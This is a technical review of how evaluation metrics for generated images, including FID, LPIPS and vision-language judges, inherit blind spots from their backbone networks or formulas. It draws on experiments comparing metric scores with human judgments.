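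They then computed the Fréchet distance with nine different networks. The large version of DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) gave the best overall results and restored the correlation with human judgments. It was trained without labels on 142 million images to produce consistent features for different views of the same picture. Its heatmaps usually covered the main object and the rest of the scene, whereas Inception-v3's covered a single object.

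ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more categories, produced heatmaps about as narrow as Inception-v3's. SwAV also did poorly, although it uses no labels. But MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, agreed with people far better than Inception-v3 did. So neither the ImageNet photographs nor the use of labels is enough to explain the failure, and what the network had to learn from the photographs also matters.

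The earlier evidence is slightly weaker because Stein and colleagues found that a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, agreed much less well with people than larger versions did. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used this small version to check whether their selected images had improved. A small change in its distance is therefore weak evidence that the images stayed the same, and the argument depends more on the visual comparison.

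The distance also depends on which version of DINOv2 is used. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a large collection of images for training generators, compared DINOv2 models with and without registers, extra inputs that reduce unusually large values in the feature maps. At the small, base and large sizes, the models with registers consistently gave lower distances. *GPIC* leaves open whether those models agree better with people, so a paper that reports a DINOv2 distance needs to name the exact network.

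### How training shapes the score

In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan tested which details of an image a network misses, which a correlation across 41 generators can't show. They made 1,427 artificial faces and edited each one to change one attribute at a time, such as adding a hat, lengthening the hair or changing the skin tone. They then built pairs of image sets that differed in how many faces had the edit, and measured the Fréchet distance between them with six networks. In a separate test, they blurred one part of the face at a time in real photographs.

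The Fréchet distance was most sensitive to hats when computed with Inception-v3 or SwAV, both trained on ImageNet, and it hardly changed when the eyes were blurred. This is a blind spot, because people would object to a portrait with blurred eyes, but a generator that always produced them would score almost as well on FID as if the eyes were sharp.

Two of the comparisons come close to controlled experiments on training. SwAV put much more weight on skin tone when it was trained on faces instead of ImageNet, with the same architecture and learning method, which points to the training data as the cause. FairFace, a network trained to classify race, age and gender, was far more sensitive to hair length than a network trained to recognize individuals, and here the training task seems to be responsible. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that hair length helps to predict perceived gender, while a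 network that recognizes people has to ignore changes of haircut. Training on faces didn't guarantee sensitivity to facial detail, however, since FairFace and the face-trained SwAV both missed distortions of the eyes, nose and mouth that the recognition network detected.

CLIP responded to every change they tested, and they recommend it over networks trained on ImageNet. But they tested the same small version of CLIP that agreed poorly with people's judgments in the study by Stein and colleagues. A network can respond to every flaw tested and still weigh those flaws differently from how people do.

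### Differences that the formula removes

Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, but is always −1 or +1, with equal chance, in generated images. FID uses only the mean and standard deviation here, and both are the same for the two sets, so FID is zero. Yet no generated image has a value near 0, where real values are most common.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for any feature distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. If the original isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one such distribution. If it is Gaussian, another can be built by independently replacing the values along each of its main axes with two equally likely points, one standard deviation either side of the mean. The proof makes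 no assumption about which network produced the features, so changing the network can't remove the problem.

Chen also built such a distribution from real Inception-v3 features of CIFAR10 images, gathering the features in two clumps. At 2,000 samples, its FID against real images was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for two separate sets of real images. (Two sets of real images don't score zero because the mean and covariance of a limited sample are inexact.) At 25,000 samples, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. FID therefore scored the altered features almost the same as real ones. Chen's own test, ZID, compares the similarities within each set. On the same features at 2,000 samples, its median score was 84.3 for the altered set and 0.32 for the real one. The difference was present in the backbone's features, so this blind spot comes from FID's formula and is not inherited from the network.

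The same weakness appears with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Chen fitted a Gaussian to real features and drew new features from it. With Inception-v3, the drawn features had an FID of 1.16, compared with 2.52 for held-out real images. With DINO, the distances were 33.9 and 76.5. The comparison favors the drawn features because Chen fitted the Gaussian to the reference sample itself. But it still shows that a newer network doesn't make the formula sensitive to the shape of the feature distribution.

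The proof concerns distributions of features, some of which may not correspond to actual pictures. Chen therefore also adjusted the pixels of 512 small images, starting from noise, until the mean and covariance of their Inception-v3 features were close to those of real ImageNet photographs. The images were still unrecognizable noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for held-out real photographs. They had to match the photographs only as a set, not one by one. The gap is larger than it would be in normal use, because 512 images are very few for 2,048 features and the optimization used the same reference set as the evaluation.

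It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary generators. Stein and colleagues found that FID and the kernel distance (KID computed with any network) ranked generators almost identically when both used the same network, which suggests that the Gaussian formula rarely changed the ranking. But Chen points out that the standard kernel distance is zero whenever two distributions agree in all moments up to the third (mean, covariance and the averages that describe skewness). The two formulas could therefore miss some of the same differences.

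FID also works poorly for the best generators. Yang and colleagues found that real ImageNet validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, while many recent generators have reported scores of about 1.5 or less, even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. Yang and colleagues propose using several networks and, for each one, dividing the generator's distance by the distance for real validation photographs. This makes results from different networks comparable, but they acknowledge that it keeps the Gaussian formula.

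### Why FID can rise when single images improve

A diffusion model usually makes better individual images with more denoising steps. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, increased the number of steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50 and calculated FID against six sets of real photographs and artwork. The quality of individual images, measured with ImageReward, an evaluator trained on human preferences, generally rose with more steps. FID improved against two sets of faces, stayed nearly flat against MJHQ-30K (a set chosen for attractive images), and got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of scenes.

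To explain the difference, Lee and Pak measured how tightly each reference set clusters in feature space, using the distance from each image to its 80th-nearest neighbor. This density accounted for 70.7% of the variation between datasets in how FID changed with the number of steps. With DINOv2 features, it accounted for 82.7%, so the dependence on the reference set doesn't come from Inception-v3 alone. The dependence also persisted with KID. However, these percentages are based on only six datasets, and density doesn't order them perfectly. COCO is slightly denser than MJHQ-30K, but FID got worse only on COCO.

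Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, looked for the features responsible. They used the fact that the Fréchet distance is the cost of moving one Gaussian onto another. If $T(x)$ is the place where the cheapest such move takes a point $x$ of the reference distribution, then the distance equals the average of $\lVert x - T(x) \rVert^2$. For any direction $w$ of length 1 in feature space, the part of the distance that lies along it is

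$$\text{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top (x - T(x))\right)^2\right].$$

These parts add up to the total FID over a full set of perpendicular directions, so each part is an exact share of it. Lee and Kim calculated the directions with the largest shares for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps against COCO, where FID was 14.6. The top three accounted for 24.0%, 3.8% and 2.5%, or 30.3% together. If all 2,048 directions contributed equally, three would account for about 0.15%.

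Lee and Kim interpreted the directions by using CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness or crowd density, and comparing the resulting differences in Inception-v3 features with each direction. The leading direction mostly matched the contrast between cluttered scenes and simple pictures of one subject. Generated images were simpler than COCO photographs and became simpler with more steps. About two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along this direction. The leading direction in DINOv2 had a similar meaning, though it matched the concepts less closely, and accounted for 14.0% of the distance.

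COCO photographs really are more cluttered, so FID is responding to a true difference between the two sets, not showing a blind spot. The mistake is to read that difference as a loss of quality in single images. The evidence for better quality also comes from a learned evaluator, ImageReward, so a human test of the same images would make the case stronger.

### Which failures a new backbone removes

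The experiments on both the network and the formula allow a fairly clear division:

| Failure | New network, same formula | Inception-v3, new formula | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting among existing face images greatly lowers FID | Almost gone with CLIP | Remains with KID | Backbone |
| Diffusion models rank too low | Gone with DINOv2 | Remains with KID | Backbone |
| Feature distributions of different shapes get the same score | Remains with DINO | Gone with ZID | Readout |
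| The effect of extra denoising steps depends on the reference set | Remains with DINOv2 | Remains with KID | Reference set |

The low ranking of diffusion models is the most convincing case of a metric inheriting its network's blind spot, because the evidence includes human judgments of many real generators and the problem goes away when only the network changes. The experiments don't establish whether Inception-v3 loses the relevant details completely or encodes them too faintly for the formulas to use. Finding out would require training new readouts on its features.

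FID is still useful for many purposes. It needs no human participants, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of diffusion models, defends such metrics as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for following a single training run, and write that high values reliably indicate failed training. They also report, based partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models, that when adjusting a model's settings improves FID, the images usually improve too. In Chen's controlled tests with 200 samples per set, FID identified the larger of two shifts in the average features 98% of the time, but it identified the larger of two reductions in variety 27% of the time, worse than chance.

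The risk is greatest when two generators differ in architecture or training, because one may reproduce ImageNet-like details more faithfully for reasons unrelated to quality. For such comparisons, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend at least repeating the measurement with a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet. Human tests may also cost less than people assume. At the rates Stein and colleagues paid, 25 participants cost about £50 per generator before platform fees. Such tests are too slow and expensive to run on every training checkpoint, but not for a final comparison between a few models.

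## Image similarity metrics: what fitting to human choices does not fix

Unlike FID, LPIPS has parameters fitted to human opinion, because its feature weights come from human choices. Fitting these weights brought the metric slightly closer to human judgment but did not remove all the faults of its backbone. LPIPS and similar metrics still give too little weight to some changes that people see, and too much to others that people can't see.

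### How well LPIPS agrees with people

The human choices come from BAPPS, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built for LPIPS. They cut patches 64 pixels wide from photographs and applied 425 distortions to them, including noise, blur, compression, small shifts and the typical errors of neural networks. The test set also contains the output of real software that enlarges, deblurs or colors pictures, or fills in missing video frames.

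Five people judged each test item, and a metric's score on an item is the share of them who made the same choice. If four of the five pick the left patch, a metric that also picks it scores 80%. The five people themselves would average 68% on that item, because the four in the majority score 80% and the other scores 20%. The human score of 73.9% is therefore not the maximum. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, put the maximum at about 80%, for a metric that always picks the majority's choice.

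Fitting the weights to human choices raised agreement with those choices on the output of real software by 1.1 points with SqueezeNet as the backbone, 0.3 with AlexNet and 1.5 with VGG. Agreement improved for 11 of the 12 combinations of backbone and software type, but the gains were small, and most of LPIPS's accuracy comes from the features it started with.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that the choices reflect what people see, not just which kind of similarity they decide to focus on. They showed people two patches for one second each and asked whether the patches were the same. Metrics that did well on this test also tended to do well on the original one, with a correlation of 0.93.

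### Better classifiers can make worse similarity metrics

Kumar and colleagues tested whether better classifiers make better backbones for similarity metrics, as one might expect if learning to recognize objects produces good features for judging similarity. They used the LPIPS distance without fitted weights on 722 networks trained on ImageNet, varying the networks' design, size and length of training.

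Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% of the ImageNet test images correctly and agreed with people 67.2% of the time. ResNet-18 classified only 52.0% correctly but reached 68.5% agreement, and ResNet-6, which has just six layers, reached 69.1%. Stopping ResNet-50's training after the first few passes through the data raised its agreement by 1.5 points, about a third of the difference in agreement between AlexNet with random weights and AlexNet after training.

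Kumar and colleagues then fitted a linear readout to the human choices in BAPPS for both ResNet-6 and the much deeper ResNet-200. **Fitting cut ResNet-6's lead by about half, from 1.5 points to 0.8.** Both networks were fitted to the same human choices with the same type of readout, so the remaining difference comes from their features. A more flexible readout might narrow it further, so the experiment doesn't prove that ResNet-200 has completely lost the information needed to match human choices.

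A classifier can ignore image differences that a similarity metric needs its features to capture. Blur, for example, doesn't change what an object is. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, which proposed a different metric in 2025, likewise suggests that LPIPS has invariances to position and texture that favor similar content over similar appearance.

Kumar and colleagues tested this plausible explanation and found no evidence for it. For pairs on which all raters agreed, they measured how much farther from the original the network placed the worse patch than the better one. If ResNet-200 had become less sensitive to distortions during training, this margin should have shrunk as the network's agreement with the raters fell, but it stayed fairly constant. The margin is an average over many distortions, however, so it could hide a loss of sensitivity to some of them. Training on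 fewer categories narrowed the gap between the two networks but did not close it, and the cause remains unresolved.

### The recovery test

Testing a metric on a dataset can reveal its mistakes only on the images in that dataset. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) used an optimizer to search for mistakes on other images. They started with an image $y$, either random noise or a heavily compressed copy of a reference photograph $x$, and adjusted its pixels to minimize the metric's distance $D(x, y)$. If $x$ is the only image with a distance of zero and the search works well, $y$ should end up identical to $x$.

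Ding and colleagues tried 17 metrics, and every search ended with a much better score than it started with. The search recovered the original image with four of the metrics, including MS-SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. Many of the others produced an image that looked worse than the starting point. This happened with DeepIQA and PieAPP, two metrics based on neural networks, even when the search started from the compressed copy. Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to features that are the same for many different images.

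Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, found that LPIPS came closer, with a search from noise recovering most of the structure and detail but leaving visible artifacts. They point out that VGG, the backbone they used for LPIPS, discards information at every stage. Their own metric, DISTS, uses a modified VGG and includes the original pixels among its features, so two different images can't have identical features. With DISTS, the search recovered the photograph from both starting points.

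The artifacts left by LPIPS don't prove that VGG gives the two images the same features, because the search can also get stuck before it reaches the best score. A metric can also pass the test and still match human judgment poorly, as the squared difference between pixels does. It passes easily because it is zero only when the images are identical. When Ding and colleagues used 11 metrics to train image-processing networks, people preferred the results from DISTS and LPIPS for deblurring, enlarging and compressing pictures, but those from MS-SSIM and the average pixel difference for removing noise.

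### Reacting to changes that people can't see

Similarity metrics also show excess sensitivity. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues measured it in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) by comparing metrics with people in the same physical units. They showed people a photograph next to a rotated, shifted, enlarged or differently lit copy and asked which one was altered. The human threshold is the amount of change at which people answer correctly 75% of the time.

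A metric has no such threshold, because even a tiny change gives a distance above zero. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues therefore converted each metric's distances to a common scale from 0 to 1, using a collection of distorted images that people had already rated. In 1,500 choices by five observers, distortions in this collection became visible at about 0.44. A metric's threshold for rotation is then the angle at which its converted distance reaches 0.44. The results for LPIPS were:

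| Change | People | LPIPS, handwritten digits | LPIPS, small pictures (CIFAR-10) | LPIPS, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.6° | 3.7° | 1.4° | 0.15° |
| Shift (visual angle) | 0.23° | 0.05° | 0.05° | 0.05° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 20% | 6.1% | 0.9% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because the human thresholds also come from ImageNet photographs. In that column, the threshold for a visible rotation was 0.15 degrees for LPIPS and 3.6 degrees for people. On the digits, LPIPS was far less sensitive to enlargement than people were. None of the six metrics in the study matched people across all the changes. For changes in the color of the light, DISTS came closest to people on small images, and PIM, a metric trained on neighboring video frames, came closest on large ones.

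These thresholds depend on the conversion, which assumes that 0.44 marks the limit of visibility for a rotation as it does for noise or blur. They also don't show that the error is inherited from the backbone. The plain pixel difference, which has no backbone, had a rotation threshold of 0.19 degrees on ImageNet photographs, almost the same as LPIPS. Both compare images position by position, and a small rotation moves nearly everything in the image.

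In a follow-up, *Response to Affine Transforms of Image Distance Metrics and Humans*, Daudén-Oliver, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the perceived difference grows as a change gets larger. They ranked photographs by how strongly people responded to each change, and compared this ranking with each metric's. For LPIPS, the correlation was 0.80 for noise and −0.90 for rotation. But they used only five photographs, and none of the correlations was statistically significant for any metric. The metrics' response curves for rotation, shift and scaling were also close in shape to the human ones, so this study adds little to the case against the metrics.

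The evidence about the backbone is better for small shifts. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) asked 30 people whether pairs of images were the same, and the answer was yes for 93.3% of identical pairs and 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift. They also shifted both distorted images in each BAPPS item by one pixel, left the reference in place, and counted how often this changed which image a metric rated closer to the reference. For LPIPS with AlexNet, the result changed in 6.8% of items when images were 64 pixels wide and 2.8% when they were 256 pixels wide.

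AlexNet shrinks its grids of features by keeping the values at only some positions, so a one-pixel shift changes which values it keeps. Ghildyal and Liu added blurring to these steps and made the first one less coarse. At 256 pixels, the share of changed choices fell to 0.7%, from 2.6% for a standard version retrained on the same human choices. This is strong evidence that the design of the backbone caused most of the error. Agreement with people barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.4%, so the usual score did not reflect the improvement.

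Excess sensitivity to texture has a different source, the LPIPS formula, which compares features place by place. Two crops from the same lawn look nearly identical to people, but the blades of grass are in different places. In an example from the 2020 study by Ding and colleagues, LPIPS scored the second crop as worse than a visibly compressed copy of the first. DISTS also compares averages of the features over the whole image, and it ranked the two images correctly. On a set of texture images, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.91 for DISTS and 0.39 for LPIPS. Much of this improvement probably comes from the change in formula, though DISTS was also trained specifically to tolerate swapping one crop of a texture for another.

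### Why high agreement can hide these errors

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Ghildyal and Liu selected the 12,227 BAPPS items on which people were unanimous. LPIPS with AlexNet matched the human choice on 92.4% of these items. Ghildyal and Liu then made tiny changes to the patch that people preferred, designed to reverse the metric's choice, and succeeded on most of the items it had matched. They judged the changes invisible from their size and by looking at the images, but did not run a new test with participants.

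An agreement score can be high despite such failures because it is an average over the distortions in a dataset. If a metric is right 92% of the time in general but always wrong about a distortion that makes up 1% of the items, its score falls by less than one percentage point. If the dataset doesn't contain the distortion, the score doesn't fall at all. Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that the content of a picture would influence people's choices less. As a result, BAPPS can't be used to test whether a metric detects a sixth finger on a hand. People were also asked only which of two patches was closer to the original, so a metric can greatly overstate the effect of an invisible shift and still rank the two patches correctly.

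Agreement also varies widely between datasets. In the 2021 study by Ding and colleagues, the rank correlation between LPIPS and human ratings was 0.93 on LIVE, an older collection of images with noise, blur and compression. On two collections of deblurred photographs, it was 0.87 and 0.35. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still use BAPPS to test how well networks match human judgments of similarity.

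Controlled tests can reveal behavior that these averages hide. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Mantiuk, 2025) applied tests from vision science to 34 metrics. LPIPS correctly predicted contrast masking, in which a busy background makes a faint pattern harder to see. But the metrics generally failed to reproduce contrast constancy, people's tendency to see fine and coarse patterns of equal contrast as equally strong once both are clearly visible.

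## Judges that look at images: lost detail and ignored detail

FID and LPIPS turn image features into a score with a fixed formula. A vision-language judge passes the features to a language model, which also reads an instruction and writes a verdict. This judge can check a picture against a long prompt and explain what is wrong with it, but its mistakes are harder to trace. If it misses a sixth finger on a hand, the features may have lost that detail, or the language model may have ignored it.

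### How a judge takes in a picture

Open vision-language models often have three main parts. An image encoder, such as CLIP's, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and computes a list of features for each one. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the instruction and writes its answer one token at a time.

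The encoder can lose a visual detail, or the language model can ignore a detail that the encoder preserved. Both parts belong to the judge's backbone, so a judge can inherit either kind of blind spot. A better encoder helps only if the encoder was losing the detail.

### Image pairs that CLIP barely separates

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that detail is lost in the encoder. They searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost alike and DINOv2 does not. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They then wrote questions about the differences they could see, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150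 pairs and 300 questions.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs. Of the models available in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat that rate, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

A model can score below chance by giving the same answer for both pictures. If the correct answers are opposite, a model that says "left" both times gets one right but earns no credit, because credit requires both. This would happen if the encoder lost the dog's direction, or if the language model ignored the picture and favored the word "left".

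To connect the failures to CLIP, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. They tested whether CLIP itself could match the two pictures in a pair to the right captions, using 15 pairs for each pattern. The CLIP model they used to find the pairs got 19.3% of the pairs right, and the best of ten CLIP-type models got 39.3%. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, one about color and appearance and the other about an object's state. Two vision-language models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

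Nine patterns is a small sample for a correlation, and a pattern such as counting could be hard for CLIP and for a language model for separate reasons. The caption test also involves CLIP's text network, which LLaVA doesn't use. Tong and colleagues got better evidence by mixing DINOv2 features into LLaVA in different proportions and training each version in the same way. Accuracy on MMVP rose as the share of DINOv2 features increased to about 75%, though the model got worse at following instructions. When they alternated patches from the two encoders instead of adding the features together, accuracy improved without this loss.

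So CLIP was at least part of the cause, but the experiment doesn't prove that CLIP had lost the details completely. Two unit-length feature vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart. CLIP's similarity score is also computed from a single vector for each image, while LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. The patch vectors may contain a detail that barely affects the whole-image vector.

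### Features that the language model leaves unused

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four encoders (CLIP, its relative SigLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet classifier) with and without a language model. The tests with a language model used versions that other researchers had connected to the same model, Vicuna v1.5. Those researchers had kept the encoders unchanged during training, so both tests used the same image features.

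In one task, the first picture has one marked point and the second has four, and the model must say which of the four corresponds to the first. Fu and colleagues compared the features at the first point with those at the other four and picked the most similar. They then put the same question to the vision-language model in words, and repeated it with a blank picture. With CLIP as the encoder, the share of correct answers was:

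| Task | Encoder features alone | Vision-language model | Vision-language model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match the same spot in two pictures of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Say which object is closer to the camera | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match parts that have the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match the style of an artwork | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
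| Find the object that differs from the others | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most tasks, the vision-language model did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. The gap was larger for DINOv2, whose accuracy at matching the same spot fell from 81.9% to 17.0%. Fu and colleagues also saw drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders to work with the language models.

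They then tested which part of the model was responsible. The same direct comparisons still worked on the image features after the projector and through most layers of the language model, so the information was generally not lost on the way. Adding vectors to the prompt and training them on 1,000 examples helped only a little, so poor wording is an unlikely cause. They also trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks.

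This is strong evidence that these models ignore visual detail, but the comparison somewhat favors the encoders. Fu and colleagues chose a suitable calculation for each task and trained an extra network for judging depth, while the vision-language model had to infer the task from the question. The encoder may also limit performance on some tasks. CLIP's features matched parts with the same function only 29.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When InternVL's encoder features did poorly on a task, the full model did poorly too.

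The two studies also got different results with DINOv2. Adding it helped on MMVP, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the model with CLIP slightly outperformed the one with DINOv2 on five of the six tasks. One likely reason is that Tong and colleagues selected pairs for MMVP that DINOv2 separates well. Another is that a language model has to learn to use an encoder's features before better features can help.

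Later work mostly supports the view that models underuse what they encode. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised accuracy in four families of models, without any training, by highlighting the image regions that a model's deeper layers had already picked out as evidence. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep the same answer to a classic visual illusion after an edit to the picture changes the correct answer. It lists both tangled visual features and the language model's habits as possible causes, so this result alone doesn't identify the faulty part.

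*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information needed to outline objects built up through the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. A detail can therefore survive the encoder and still fade before the model answers. The language model can also compensate for flaws in the encoder, so the judge does not necessarily inherit them. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues weakened the exchange of information between patches in three CLIP-based models, and the language model largely made up for it.

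Both kinds of failure can occur in the same model. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four open models factual questions about pictured people, landmarks, animals and plants. They also checked whether each model could confirm the right name and reject three wrong ones. When a model passed this check but had answered the question incorrectly, they asked it again with the name included. Some errors arose before recognition and others after it. They caution that this classification of errors doesn't establish causes, and a model that fails the name check may never have learned the name.

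### Errors that judges miss

Judging differs from answering a question about a detail because a judge has to notice flaws that nobody has pointed out. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured this ability with the FOCUS benchmark. It has 4,089 cases, each with a prompt, a good output and a copy with a flaw added. In 1,726 cases the output is a text answer, usually about a picture, and in 2,363 it is a generated picture. The flaws fall into 40 categories. For example, an answer may call a dalmatian a labrador or misstate a number, and a picture may have a shadow pointing toward the light or a misspelled shop sign.

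Gemini models produced the good outputs and the altered copies. Human annotators reviewed every alteration and marked 992 as harmless, such as a paraphrase that deserves the same score as the original. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all at their highest reasoning settings.

Khan and colleagues tested three ways of judging. In single scoring, the judge grades each output separately, and a miss means that the flawed copy gets the same score as the sound one. In pairwise comparison, a miss means that the judge doesn't choose the sound output as the only winner. They ran each comparison in both orders. In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees the sound output as a model answer, and a miss means that it gives the flawed copy a perfect score. The miss rates were:

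| Way of judging | Output | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scoring, plain instruction | Text | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Single scoring, plain instruction | Picture | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Single scoring, separate criteria | Text | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Single scoring, separate criteria | Picture | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
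| Pairwise, separate criteria | Text | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Pairwise, separate criteria | Picture | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Reference-guided | Text | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |
| Reference-guided | Picture | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |

With a plain instruction, three of the four judges missed more than half of the flawed pictures. Adding a general rubric without separate criteria often made little difference, and it raised Claude's miss rate for pictures to 56.3%, the highest in the study. Gemini usually did best with pictures, though it may have had an advantage because Gemini models made the outputs.

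In single scoring of text answers, judges found it hardest to detect wrong visual details, such as objects and colors, and misread context, such as cultural cues. In pictures, they found violations of physics or common sense hardest to detect, in both single scoring and pairwise comparison, and clashing styles and incomplete scenes easiest. When they had a reference picture, they found errors in written text and symbols unusually hard to detect.

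The miss rates are harder to interpret because scores also changed after harmless edits. Scoring pictures on separate criteria cut GPT-5.4's misses from 53.6% to 34.0%, but the share of harmless edits that left its scores unchanged also fell, from 62.7% to 43.0%, so much of the apparent improvement may not be better detection. On text answers with separate criteria, its scores stayed the same for 28.2% of flawed copies and 28.4% of harmless ones. The measure also counts any change in score as a detection, even an increase, so the true miss rates for single scoring could be higher.

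Pairwise comparison has a similar drawback. With separate criteria, the judges rated pairs with only harmless differences as equally good just 11% to 22% of the time, and otherwise preferred one output for no good reason. They missed fewer real flaws than in single scoring but reacted more to differences that didn't matter.

### Tracing the missed errors

In the pairwise comparisons, a sound picture and its flawed copy differ by one edit. If the encoder gave both the same features, a judge would have to guess and would pick the sound one about half the time. Judges with separate criteria picked it 74% to 82% of the time. For many of the edits, then, some difference must have reached the language model, so complete loss in the encoder can explain only part of the problem.

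That difference may not have been the flaw itself, because editing a picture can leave other traces, and the judges also chose winners among harmless pairs. A flaw is also easier to find when the original is next to the copy, so a detail could be strong enough to detect in a comparison but too faint for a judge that sees only one picture. Khan and colleagues varied the instructions and the judging method but not the encoders, so their results can't show how many of the remaining misses came from the encoder and how many from the language model.

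Khan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the Gemini judge's written justifications mentioned errors that its scores did not reflect. Some did, more often in single scoring than in pairwise comparison. In these cases the backbone had clearly detected the error, and the fault lay in the step from verdict to score. But counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly. In most misses the justification didn't mention the flaw at all, as one would expect whether the detail was lost or ignored.

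More reasoning didn't reliably help when Khan and colleagues reran the tests at low, medium and high reasoning settings. For single scoring, more reasoning helped with text answers, but the medium setting was best with pictures. In pairwise comparisons, high settings generally did worse than low or medium ones. These results are consistent with the encoder losing details, since reasoning can't restore them. But they don't confirm that explanation, because a language model can also reason at length without using the picture, and Khan and colleagues had no access to the reasoning traces.

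Changing the reference helped more with pictures. When Khan and colleagues used a different correct picture as the reference, Qwen3.5's miss rate fell from 27.8% to 17.3%, and Gemini's from 21.7% to 16.5%. They suggest that judges benefit from references that look different but have the right content. However, a miss in this test means that the judge gave a flawed picture a perfect score, so a judge might avoid a miss without noticing the flaw, just by taking off a point because the picture looks unlike its reference.

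### Where newer models stand

Newer models outperform people on some visual tasks but still fail at others that people find easy. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real scenes. On questions about which objects are closer or further left, it scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%, although the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. In simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models.

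*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 tests, including counting connected shapes and areas enclosed by lines. People averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The two-year-old results on CLIP-blind pairs are a poor guide to current judges' visual abilities, but current models still make visual errors.

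*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how reliably 18 models answer 544 simple questions, with and without pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The questions come in groups of four closely related ones. When a model had to answer a whole group correctly and do so consistently across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%. The top score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

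Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often models make visual mistakes in ordinary use. The 73% also describes what the questions required, not which part of the model failed. A miscount of the mugs could start in the encoder or in the language model's counting.

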